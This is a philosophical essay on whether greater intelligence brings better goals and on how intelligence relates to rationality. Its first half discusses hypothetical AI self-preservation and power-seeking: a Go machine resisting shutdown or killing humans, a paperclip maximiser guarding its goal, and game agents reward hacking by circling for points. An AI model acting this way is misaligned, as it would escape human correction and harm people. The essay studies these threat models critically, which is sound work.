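The claim about likelihood is harder to settle. An exception for black holes would be strange because our knowledge of black holes comes from the rest of physics, so an agent that knew the rest would already have most of what it needed to understand them. People dispute whether knowledge of what is worth pursuing follows from other knowledge in the same way.

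### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon use the idea of breadth to attack the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, because the superintelligence that escapes our control is like us but more capable. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given. The argument therefore equivocates, and its conclusion does not follow.

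Müller and Cannon argue that using instrumental intelligence throughout would not repair the argument, because a purely instrumental chess program deals only with the board and so threatens nobody. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous by working out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon reply that such a machine has moved beyond the game to a wider "frame", as people also do. An adult playing chess with a child may let the child win so that both enjoy themselves, or may leave the game to deal with something more important. If a machine can widen its frame to include power stations, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters.

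They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose it to win the war.

The comparison with the general shows less than intended, because her goal is still to win the war. When she gives up a battle, she abandons a means, as the tin collector does by closing an exhausted mine. To illustrate a choice of final goals, the general would have to ask whether the war was worth winning, and a gifted general may never do so. The chess game with the child is a better example, though the adult may have cared more from the start about the child's enjoyment than about winning.

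Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who accept the usual argument suppose that this machine could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things matter more than winning at Go, that it is responsible for its actions, or that it should avoid stabbing someone because stabbing hurts. Müller and Cannon call this line between what the machine can and cannot think arbitrary.

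The claim that some thoughts are inaccessible to an intelligent machine is less arbitrary than it looks, because some of those thoughts combine a fact with an evaluation. A machine clever enough to threaten or bribe its opponents must know that stabbing hurts, but it might not conclude that it should avoid hurting them.

Müller and Cannon conclude that no single kind of intelligence is both general enough to escape our control and too narrow to reflect on its goals. They don't conclude that AI is safe, and they allow that a highly capable instrumental system could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

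### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, including the thought that some things matter more than Go. But more intelligence can make a thought less strongly accessible. For example, a clever agent is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

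Whether the Go machine would accept that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal, depends on what "negative utility" means. Häggström says that to a machine that cares only about Go, it means fewer wins at Go. If killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged, the claim is false and a superintelligent machine will reject it. One could instead define negative utility independently of the machine's goal, for instance as more suffering or more violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine could then accept the claim, but it might not care about negative utility in that sense.

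The first answer is too hasty. People who call killing bad don't mean that it makes anyone lose at Go, and a machine that understands people would know that. The argument therefore depends on the second answer, that a machine could understand and accept a moral claim without being motivated by it.

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but never do so, reflect without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. Häggström rules out inability, because a superintelligence by definition has all our relevant abilities. He also rules out revision without action, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often such a machine would reflect on its final goals. His main claim is that it would hardly ever revise them, because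 it would judge any change by the goal it already had.

Suppose a friend urges the tin collector to devote herself to protecting forests. She expects to end up with 1,000 tonnes of tin if she keeps her goal and 50 tonnes if she changes it. If she compares the two outcomes by the amount of tin, she will keep her goal, however well she understands the case for forests. Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. Judged by that goal, changing it would be bad, since he might then join the other side.

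An agent like this would change its goal only in special circumstances. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to the most paperclips.

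### Whether the reply assumes what is in dispute

The tin collector keeps her goal only because she measures both futures in tin. If changing her goal would save 5,000 hectares of forest, the change is better when measured in hectares of forest. She could also ask in which future she would do more good. Häggström's reply assumes that she will measure in tin because collecting tin is still her goal. This contradicts, but does not refute, Müller and Cannon's belief that a general reasoner can ask which of two goals is better, without meaning "better for tin", and can act on the answer.

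The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't notice that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

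The answer also makes final goals hard to identify. One woman might want tin, and another might want tin until she finds something worthier. They could behave identically for forty years, and we would discover the difference only if one of them began pursuing something else. If we can always redescribe a change of final goal as the discovery of what the agent wanted all along, then final goals are unchanging by definition, and we can't use that claim to predict what either woman will do.

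Comparing goals with beliefs shows why the assumption needs support. A historian also has to start from her present outlook, but she doesn't ask which conclusion would best preserve it. She can begin by believing that a battle took place at a certain bridge and end up convinced that it didn't. If final goals were like beliefs, the tin collector could start from her present goal and still give it up through reasoning. Häggström could answer that the historian's beliefs change because of evidence, and that it is unclear what could change a goal in the same way. That is a real difficulty for Müller and Cannon, but they could try to resolve it, because the objection isn't true by definition.

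Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström suggests that this may be a sign of confusion rather than intelligence, because we don't know what our final goals are and try out several until one suits us. He says that one of the nearest human equivalents to a machine that sticks to its goal is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the drug. But the addict is a strange model of clear thinking, since many addicts want to be rid of the craving they act on.

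Dung offers another explanation, that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. However, a hunger striker will starve for a cause, which is hard to explain if the cause matters to her only as a means to satisfying drives. Dung also suggests that intelligence and final goals may be independent in machines but not in people. If so, the argument from breadth might apply to the tin collector but not to the paperclip maximiser.

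### Coherent positions that are false

The choice of goals is a domain only if one can get it right or wrong, which someone could deny by saying that no goal is better than any other. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn about human extinction could then say only that it is bad according to their own ethics, with no way to discuss whether they are right. Häggström, who is sceptical about objective moral truths, calls this a straw man and says that he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He is right that such discussions are possible, since two people who hate suffering can argue about which policy causes less of it, whether or not there is an objective truth about suffering. But they may have no argument to offer someone who doesn't mind suffering.

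Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths. Omnizoid, who puts the chance that they are right at about 85 per cent, compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that there can't be married bachelors. These facts are discovered by reasoning rather than observation, so a machine that could discover them should be able to find moral truths as well. Omnizoid also argues that natural selection shaped our brains for survival and breeding, but we have used them to work out that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational.

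The philosopher Richard Y Chappell replied in a comment on the essay that intelligence is roughly procedural rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, and that wisdom is roughly substantive rationality. He compares all possible beliefs to a giant spider's web with many clusters, each a fully coherent set of beliefs. A thinker starts somewhere in the web, and reasoning leads her along a strand to a nearby cluster. Nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the coherent false ones, so from most starting points she would never reach the truth, however well she reasoned.

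The tin collector may be in one of the false clusters. She believes that only tin is worth having and that people who disagree have been misled by sentiment. If she notices that she also enjoys tennis, she can make her views more coherent by dismissing the enjoyment as a distraction.

Omnizoid replied that reasoning not only makes our beliefs coherent but also lets us grasp new and deep truths. Someone who at first saw nothing wrong with indifference to future Tuesdays might realize on reflection that something is wrong with it. But people with opposite views report such experiences, and Chappell notes that plenty of smart philosophers hold misguided views.

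The comparison with mathematics also supports Chappell. A mathematician who makes a mistake can expect someone to check her proof and show her the error. A historian with a coherent but false account may find a document that disproves it. It is hard to think of a proof or document that would show the tin collector that she is mistaken, because she already accepts every fact about tin, tennis and forests that her critics accept.

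Chappell thinks we can reasonably believe we are on the right track because of our starting points, not our intelligence. The awkward consequence is that the tin collector could say the same about her own starting points. Either Chappell or the tin collector has been lucky in where they started, and neither can prove which by reasoning alone.

Another commenter, yefreitor, accused Omnizoid of arguing in a circle. Parfit's man is well informed and coherent but wants something ridiculous. If the example works, it shows that this combination is possible, so one can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent would have no ridiculous wants. Omnizoid answered that a superintelligence would avoid them for the same reason it would reason well in general, which is the claim yefreitor had questioned.

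People on the other side can make the same kind of mistake. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes intelligence, which accepts a goal and works within it, from wisdom, which asks whether to pursue the goal at all. In support, the paper cites the orthogonality thesis and correctly points out that the thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. But anyone who accepts the argument from breadth already thinks the thesis is false.

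Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If reflection leads every intelligent agent to the one true morality, there is only one resting place. But there might also be a moderate number of resting places, as in Chappell's web. Intelligent agents then couldn't keep just any goal, but their final goals would still depend heavily on their initial ones.

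Mooney, who doesn't believe in objective moral truths, thinks that intelligence can still influence people's values. Someone who gets better at imagining life as a slave, for example, will be less likely to support slavery. He adds that this may not help in the most basic cases. Anyone who knows what people and paperclips are can already see what would be lost by turning people into paperclips. If an agent knows this and still prefers the paperclips, making it more intelligent may not change its preference.

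### Learning ethics along with everything else

These arguments treat moral insight as something an already intelligent agent might or might not reach. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that agents may instead develop it as they become intelligent. If so, it would be hard to remove without damaging their ability to solve other problems.

His main evidence comes from children. An infant depends on the people around her, so she has to learn to predict them by working out what they want and believe, even when it differs from her own wants and beliefs. She also has to trust people before she can know that they deserve it, because she needs experience of trusting people to learn whom to trust. In their second year, children try to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward. Three- and four-year-olds will resist an adult's rule if they think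 it harmful or unfair.

Adults also seem to use general abilities when they make ethical judgements. Ethical judgement relies heavily on a brain network that people also use to remember, imagine the future and infer what others are thinking, and brain-imaging studies have found no separate moral module.

Railton found a hint of the same thing when he polled his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, you save five workers by waving them off the track, but another worker follows the same signal onto the track and dies. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the students said you should wave. In another case, you beckon a man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley before it hits the five. One person again dies instead of five, but 60 to 70 per cent said you should not beckon. Most students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning but not for waving. Railton concludes that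 they were imagining what kind of person would do such a thing, which takes the same skill as predicting people in everyday life. He describes the polls as only suggestive.

If ethical and general learning have a common root, agents who lack one should often be weak in the other. Railton cites research in which psychopaths had serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad consequences, even for themselves. But he acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community's knowledge is easier than building it, and that a community of such people would learn less than one whose members share what they know.

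That is plausible for communities, but it doesn't account for the single exploiter. The skills Railton describes are as useful to a confidence trickster as to a nurse, since both need to know what people want and whom they trust. Railton wants machines to give other people's goals weight for their own sake, but being able to predict people doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to do that. He also argues that superintelligent machines should be able to see that people are more valuable as partners than as servants, which gives the machines a reason to cooperate only as long as it is true.

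Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models acquire knowledge and values at the same time, because they learn from text in which people express the two together. On this view, a model asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training text makes that a plausible next step.

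Heylighen thinks that these values also help a model reason by directing it to what is relevant. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have to check everything for its effect on their number, including hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to check how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but can lead to rust. No computer could check all of this, which is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision.

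The frame problem rules out a perfect paperclip maximiser, but an imperfect one could manage with rules of thumb, as people do. A tin collector, for example, ignores sunspots because they have never affected her supply of tin. She needs a good sense of what is relevant to collecting tin, but she can have that without any sense of whether tin is worth collecting.

Still, Heylighen is right that language models start from human writing rather than a blank page. If Chappell's web is accurate, this matters a great deal, because it may put them near the clusters that people occupy. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives an example in which a model, asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, refused and gave sound moral reasons. The paper concludes that we can't simply assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive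 understanding of morality. That seems correct, but human writing also contains the thoughts of swindlers and tyrants, and a model that can explain why an act is wrong won't necessarily avoid it.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung thinks the argument from breadth rests on a misunderstanding of the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to ethical questions and write the best ethics papers, and still have no interest in doing what it ought to do.

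*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* sets out an argument that general reasoning extends to the choice of goals if there are moral truths. Intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so they would tend to have true moral beliefs. Those beliefs would constrain their final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a good reason and a motive not to do it. Superintelligent agents would therefore be likely to be moral.

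But each step describes a tendency, and tendencies can weaken when combined. Suppose that intelligence correlated at .5 with true moral belief, and that true moral belief correlated at .5 with good goals. If intelligence affected goals only through beliefs, its correlation with good goals would be .25 (.5 × .5). Differences in intelligence would then account for only about 6 per cent of the differences in how good agents' goals were. A commenter on the post similarly objected that the steps show only the direction of an effect, so they don't justify the word "likely".

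Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether and how beliefs motivate people. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it, while Hume denied that beliefs can motivate anyone without a desire. Today, moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it, and externalists hold that she may have none.

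Häggström accepts that his case against revising goals would mostly fail if an objective morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and knowing it would compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

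Many internalists also hold a weaker view than Häggström's condition requires. Some say only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and many allow that other motives can outweigh this motivation. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and the tin collector's love of tin might be stronger than her conscience.

Dung argues that even the strongest internalism offers no reassurance about superintelligence. A professor of moral philosophy might say all the right things about what one ought to do and feel no inclination to do any of them. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into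 paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

The professor's case shows that the argument from breadth uses "reasons well" in two senses, much as the argument that Müller and Cannon criticise uses "intelligence" in two senses. Reasoning well about what is worth pursuing can mean reliably giving the right answers, or sincerely accepting them in a way that moves one to act. Solving problems across many domains is evidence only of the first, because that is what an examiner could test. The professor can give the right answers and keeps her goals anyway, so to give them up she would also have to accept those answers sincerely and be moved by them.

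Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation, and ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation would be dangerous. Perhaps it wouldn't, but the paperclip maximiser and the tin collector do have motivation and lack only moral motivation.

Dung's own defence is conditional on the claim that only what serves an agent's existing goals can motivate it. Someone who thinks that recognising a good reason can create a new motive will reject that claim, so Dung also looks for evidence in how developers train machines. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as possible, and developers can choose almost any rule for giving the reward. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing properly. They became very skilled at this pointless behaviour, but becoming skilled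 did not lead them to correct it.

These programs are narrow, so they are weak evidence about an agent that can reflect. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether developers could train broad, real-world ability with just any reward. If only some rewards work, that would indirectly limit the goals a superintelligence could have. It is also unclear how far his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways.

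An agent that did give up worthless goals might still alarm us. Suppose the right goal is to create as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom has pointed out that a superintelligence with that goal would have strong reasons to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure. So the argument from breadth, even if sound, wouldn't show that a superintelligence would have goals we liked.

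### Inferring morality from machine intelligence

Most people seem to expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with 3,895 participants. In some of them, participants read about a person called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the agent would be. They generally rated the more intelligent agent as more moral.

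This could mean only that participants reasonably expected an intelligent agent to understand morality better. So in three of the studies, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (such as understanding norms and predicting harm) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help others and be fair). They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

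In one of these studies, Tom or OmegaAI began with very low intelligence and became extremely intelligent after a scientific breakthrough. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale, and ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. In another study, participants said they expected the increase in intelligence to make both agents more motivated to act morally and more dangerous.

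Some of the rise in OmegaAI's motivation rating may come from starting with a machine of very low intelligence. Such a machine hardly seems capable of wanting to help anyone, so participants may have rated its motivation low without thinking it selfish. Comparing a fairly intelligent machine with a very intelligent one would better test whether people think more intelligence brings better goals.

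Myers and Everett are clear that their participants' beliefs don't determine whether the orthogonality thesis is true. They also note that the more capable AI systems now in use tend to match human moral intuitions more closely. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that a capable model without that training, or one retrained to remove its effects, doesn't show the same match. People who judge a model's morality by its intelligence may therefore be right about most models they encounter but badly wrong about one whose developer skipped safety training.

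## What a theory of cognition needs each notion for

Knowing how intelligent a machine is does not tell us what its goals are or whether its beliefs make sense, so a theory of minds needs other notions too. Coelho Mollo proposes that a notion belongs in such a theory only if it adds something to explanations that other notions don't. For example, some scientists and philosophers call bacteria and plants slightly intelligent. Coelho Mollo objects that calling them cognitive would be just as informative, if researchers find that they process information or maintain themselves in the right way. The word "intelligent" adds something only if it means more, for example that behaviour is general, flexible, goal-directed and responsive to experience.

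Rationality should pass the same test. Once we know how intelligent someone is, we should learn something further from hearing how rational she is.

### Explaining success and explaining choices

Intelligence explains why an agent succeeds at new tasks. Suppose the industrialist buys a failing brewery and it makes a profit within a year. She may have been lucky, hired a good manager, or run a brewery before. If none of these is true, her intelligence is a good explanation.

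Saying that she solved a new problem because she is intelligent rules out luck and experience, and it predicts that she would also do well with a bakery. The explanation can still look empty. If intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, it resembles the claim by Molière's doctor that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. To explain how she solves problems, a theory needs an account of her memory, learning and reasoning. Coelho Mollo identifies intelligence by behaviour and treats what produces it as a separate question, whose answer may differ between creatures.

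We use the notion of rationality mainly to assess people. A person's beliefs about a brewery, for example, are rational if they fit together and fit her evidence, whether or not the brewery makes money. We also use the notion to predict what people will do. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) takes an example from the Sherlock Holmes story "A Scandal in Bohemia". Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent, Irene Adler, has hidden. Watson throws a smoke bomb and shouts "fire", and she runs to the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he knew she wanted to keep the photograph and believed fire would destroy it, and he assumed she would act accordingly.

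Holmes could predict that Irene Adler would rush to the hidden photograph when she thought her house was on fire, without knowing how clever she was. He needed to know that to predict what she did next. Adler works out that Holmes has tricked her, follows him home in disguise, and leaves the country with the photograph before he comes back for it. Both responses were rational, given what she wanted and believed, but only the second took unusual ability, which Holmes had underestimated.

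### One mistake and three historians

Suppose two letters survive about a Cornish tin mine. One, dated 5 November 1640, reports that the mine is working at full strength. The other, dated 10 February 1640, reports that it has flooded. A historian concludes that the mine flooded in the winter and had recovered by the autumn. But until 1752 the English year officially began on 25 March, so February 1640 came three months after November 1640. The flood therefore came after the report of full strength, and neither letter shows that the mine recovered.

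One historian might make this mistake because she has never heard of the old calendar and has no reason to suspect it existed. She needs to learn about it, but she reasons well from what she knows, so her mistake is not a sign of low intelligence or irrationality.

Another knows about the calendar but has 200 letters to put in order. Some of the writers started the year in January and others in March, and he loses track of who used which date. He is already as careful as he can be, so telling him to take more care won't help. He needs a table of dates, or a colleague with a better memory.

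A third historian also knows about the calendar and redates every other letter correctly. But her ancestors owned the mine and she likes to think they saved it, so she never applies the rule to this letter, though she could have got the answer right without help. A table wouldn't help unless she consulted it, but hiding the name of the mine while she dated the letters might.

Hiding the name would also show which kind of mistake a historian had made, because the third historian would get the order right and the second would still lose track. They differ roughly as Stanovich distinguishes the ability to think carefully from the inclination to do it.

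Real mistakes often involve both limited ability and irrationality. If the second historian knows that he loses track and is still certain of his conclusion, he is irrational as well as not able enough for the task. Wishful thinking is also easier when the pile of letters is large and confusing. But the two faults are still distinct, and correcting one may leave the other.

### Whether anything with beliefs is already rational

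The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett give a reason to doubt that a theory can separate the two notions so neatly. They hold that only a largely rational creature can have beliefs and goals at all. Applied to problem-solving, the argument runs:

1. Anything that solves problems has goals, and beliefs about how to achieve them.
2. We can ascribe beliefs and goals only to something largely rational.
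3. If nobody could ascribe beliefs and goals to something, even in principle, it has none.
4. So anything that solves problems is largely rational.

The first premise is plausible for people and for most animals we would call intelligent. But anyone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour can reject it. Block's machine, for example, gives sensible answers by looking up its replies in a giant table, without obviously believing anything.

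The second premise is the controversial one, but examples like the following support it. Suppose a man says that it is pouring with rain, that he hates getting wet, and that he will therefore sunbathe in the garden. We would suspect that he was joking or didn't know what "rain" meant. Blatant inconsistency is good evidence that we have misunderstood someone, as we should expect if having beliefs requires being rational.

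Davidson applies this to preferences. According to Cherniak, he doubts that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. If Davidson is right, the industrialist doesn't really have circular preferences among tennis, history and tin-making, and we must have misread her. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways best explained by inconsistent preferences. That seems true of the industrialist. Her preferences are inconsistent, but they are easy to understand because we know she chose whichever activity was better in two respects out of three.

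Dennett's version is more demanding. As Stich (1985) explains in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Dennett thinks that we treat anything with beliefs as an "intentional system". Such a system believes what it ought to believe, given its senses, needs and history. It also wants what it ought to want, and acts rationally on those beliefs and desires. When someone sincerely contradicts himself, there is no coherent way to describe what he believes. On this view, no experiment could show that people infer irrationally, because inferring means forming new beliefs from old ones, and a creature that did this irrationally would have no beliefs to infer from.

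Stich answers with an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, a variant of Wason's card problem. Each of four cards has a mask over its left or right half. People have to say which masks they must remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. They need to unmask the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right. Only five of 128 university students got this right.

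Many participants said they needed to see only the first of these cards. When the experimenters asked them to remove both masks, they found a circle under each. The second card now had a circle on the left and none on the right, so it broke the rule. Many participants agreed that it did, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first. We can say exactly what these participants believed, even though their beliefs were irrational.

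Stich proposes that we ascribe beliefs to creatures that resemble us in the relevant ways, whether or not they are rational. We can still say what the participants believed about the cards because we can easily imagine making their mistake. The man in the garden baffles us because we can't imagine planning to sunbathe in a downpour while hating to get wet.

Stich thinks Davidson is closer to this view than to Dennett's, because Davidson requires a believer to have a pattern of beliefs much like the interpreter's. Davidson also argues that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because an interpreter who knew everything could interpret us and would have to share most of our beliefs to do so. Stich objects that this argument assumes its conclusion, since such an interpreter could understand us only if most of our beliefs were true.

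Stich's proposal explains the card experiment well, but it ties belief closely to human ways of thinking. Coelho Mollo asks that an account of intelligence not favour any one species, and we can reasonably ask the same of an account of belief. By Stich's standard, an alien who reasoned perfectly but very differently from us might have fewer beliefs than a human who reasoned badly. Resemblance to us may be better evidence that we will find someone easy to understand than that they have beliefs.

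### Natural selection and true beliefs

Stich attributes a second argument to Dennett, though he finds it only sketched in Dennett's work. True beliefs generally help animals survive, so natural selection favours ways of thinking that usually lead to truth. Such ways of thinking are rational, so evolved creatures like us must be rational.

Stich rejects both premises. Against the first, he cites experiments in which John Garcia and colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single experience the rats avoided that flavour, as though the food had made them ill, and other researchers found the same effect even when the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. In the wild, many illnesses have other causes, so this way of learning may be wrong more often than right. It could still be worth having. If a rat falls ill after eating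 ten different foods, two of them poisonous, avoiding all ten means being wrong about eight and missing some harmless meals, but avoiding none could kill it.

Against the second premise, Stich describes a species of toad that learns in one attempt not to eat a nasty kind of millipede, but keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is too full of them to jump. Its way of choosing food usually works but is hard to call rational when applied to pellets. Stich concedes that people may not know what counts as rational for a toad, but he thinks humans make the same kind of mistake. We expect causes to resemble their effects, which may have served our ancestors well enough but is a poor way to find out what causes cancer.

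These examples also count against any general inference from success to rationality. A method can serve an animal well throughout its natural life even if a rational creature would not use it everywhere. This is less of a worry for a general problem-solver, which by definition copes with unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones and so must at least notice when pellets are not food.

### Cherniak's minimal rationality

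Cherniak agrees with Davidson and Dennett that having beliefs requires some rationality, but argues that it requires far less than they suppose.

He first considers a theory that requires none, on which people believe whatever they would say yes to. On this theory, Adler could agree that fire destroys photographs and that her house was on fire, want above all to save her photograph, and stay in her chair. Since her beliefs would have no particular connection to her actions, Holmes could predict nothing from them.

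A theory that requires perfect rationality is no more useful. It demands that people draw every inference that would help them and remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. Cherniak points out that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the universe ran down, would have limits. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Generations of mathematicians accepted the axioms of arithmetic without being able to work out whether the conjecture followed from them, and nobody concluded that they didn't really believe the axioms.

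Cherniak requires a believer to draw some of the useful inferences from her beliefs and to remove some of the inconsistencies among them. A woman who lives below a dam and doesn't want to drown might be said to believe that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she would never conclude that the dam will break, or draw any other conclusion that mattered to her from any of her supposed beliefs, then by this standard she has no beliefs. A believer must also avoid doing too many things that make no sense given her beliefs. Otherwise a creature that moved at random would qualify as a believer, because it would eventually do something sensible.

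Dennett had asked how anyone could choose a standard lower than perfection without being arbitrary. Cherniak answers that psychology helps to set the standard, because some inferences are harder than others for a given creature, and people don't think about all their beliefs at once. Suppose you believe that your landlord will be angry if you play the trumpet, and that you are playing it. Not being able to conclude that he will be angry is a serious failure if you are thinking about both beliefs, but only forgetfulness if you are thinking about just one. The third historian never thinks about the old calendar and her ancestors' letter together, which is why we can say that she has the belief about the calendar and still gets the date wrong.

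The standard remains vague, but Cherniak thinks it can still be useful. You can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair without knowing how much weight it would bear.

He also distinguishes the rationality people need in order to have beliefs from the rationality they ought to have. A person ought to draw every sound inference that she is able to draw and that seems useful to her. Suppose that one morning the third historian could draw 10,000 sound inferences, of which 100 seem useful. If she draws 60 of those, that may be enough for her to count as having beliefs, but it is 40 fewer than she ought to draw. Nobody should want her to draw the other 9,900, many of which would be worthless, such as inferring from "the mine flooded" that the mine flooded and the mine flooded.

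The argument from problem-solving to rationality depends on what "largely rational" means. If it means minimally rational, the argument may well be sound, but its conclusion is modest. All three historians are rational in this sense, and so is anyone who plans her investments by horoscope. If "largely rational" means as rational as one ought to be, the second premise is false.

### Belief without any rationality

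Some philosophers think even Cherniak's minimum is too much. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels mainly criticize the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis held that a word like "gluon" means whatever plays a certain role in a theory, in this case particle physics. Similarly, he held that "belief" means whatever plays a certain role in the everyday psychology we use to predict one another. Part of that psychology is that people act more or less sensibly on their beliefs, so on Lewis's view believers are at least minimally rational by definition.

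Smithies and colleagues accept that experiments on reasoning don't refute Lewis, since the people in them easily meet a minimal standard of rationality. They argue instead that ordinary human irrationality shades into more extreme kinds, and that we can conceive of whole communities of believers who aren't even minimally rational, even if nobody is actually like this. On their view, we also know our beliefs from the inside, as feelings of conviction, so "belief" isn't just a term in a theory for predicting behaviour.

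If they are right, having beliefs doesn't guarantee any rationality, but using them to solve problems still does. A man whose strong feelings of conviction had no sensible connection with one another or with what he did might still have beliefs. But if he ran a tin works, a brewery and a bakery at a profit, those beliefs couldn't explain his success. So a theory that explains an agent's intelligence by its beliefs has to treat that agent as minimally rational, whichever side is right about what belief is.

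### Cohen on rational competence

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, which first appeared in 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended a much stronger claim about human beings. He accepted that people make many mistakes in reasoning, but argued that no experiment could show a fault in their underlying competence. Stich sets out the argument, which comes to this:

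1. The evidence for which inferences are correct is people's intuitions about particular inferences.
2. A theory of correct reasoning is the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions.
3. A psychological theory of people's competence in reasoning is also the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions.
4. So the two theories contain the same principles, and people's competence can't be irrational.

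Cohen compares reasoning to language. A native speaker who is tired or distracted may produce an ungrammatical sentence, but this doesn't show that she has the wrong grammar in her head. If Cohen is right, people who think that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller have made something like a slip of the tongue.

Stich uses the same comparison to object that people don't all have the same grammar. English and Korean speakers have very different grammars, and even two English speakers may differ. People may also differ in their competence at reasoning, and whether they do is a question for psychologists. If they do, we need to know whose competence sets the standard for correct reasoning, whereas linguists needn't ask whose dialect is correct. It would be absurd to say that any inference is correct for a person if it fits that person's own competence.

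We also can't simply treat the majority's inferences as correct. Suppose the tin works has its best month ever, and the industrialist praises the foreman. The next month's output is closer to average, and she concludes that praise makes people lazy. But a record month usually involves some luck, so output would probably have fallen anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Stich thinks it very likely that most people ignore it, and that if they do, they infer badly.

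Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett suggested using the considered judgement of experts as the standard. This explains why someone who learns what statisticians think about record months tends to distrust her own first reaction. But we would have to decide who counts as an expert, since astrologers also have considered judgements. Some standards can be supported by arguments that don't appeal to experts. For example, we can show the industrialist why she shouldn't price a bet on one event below a bet that both that event and another will happen.

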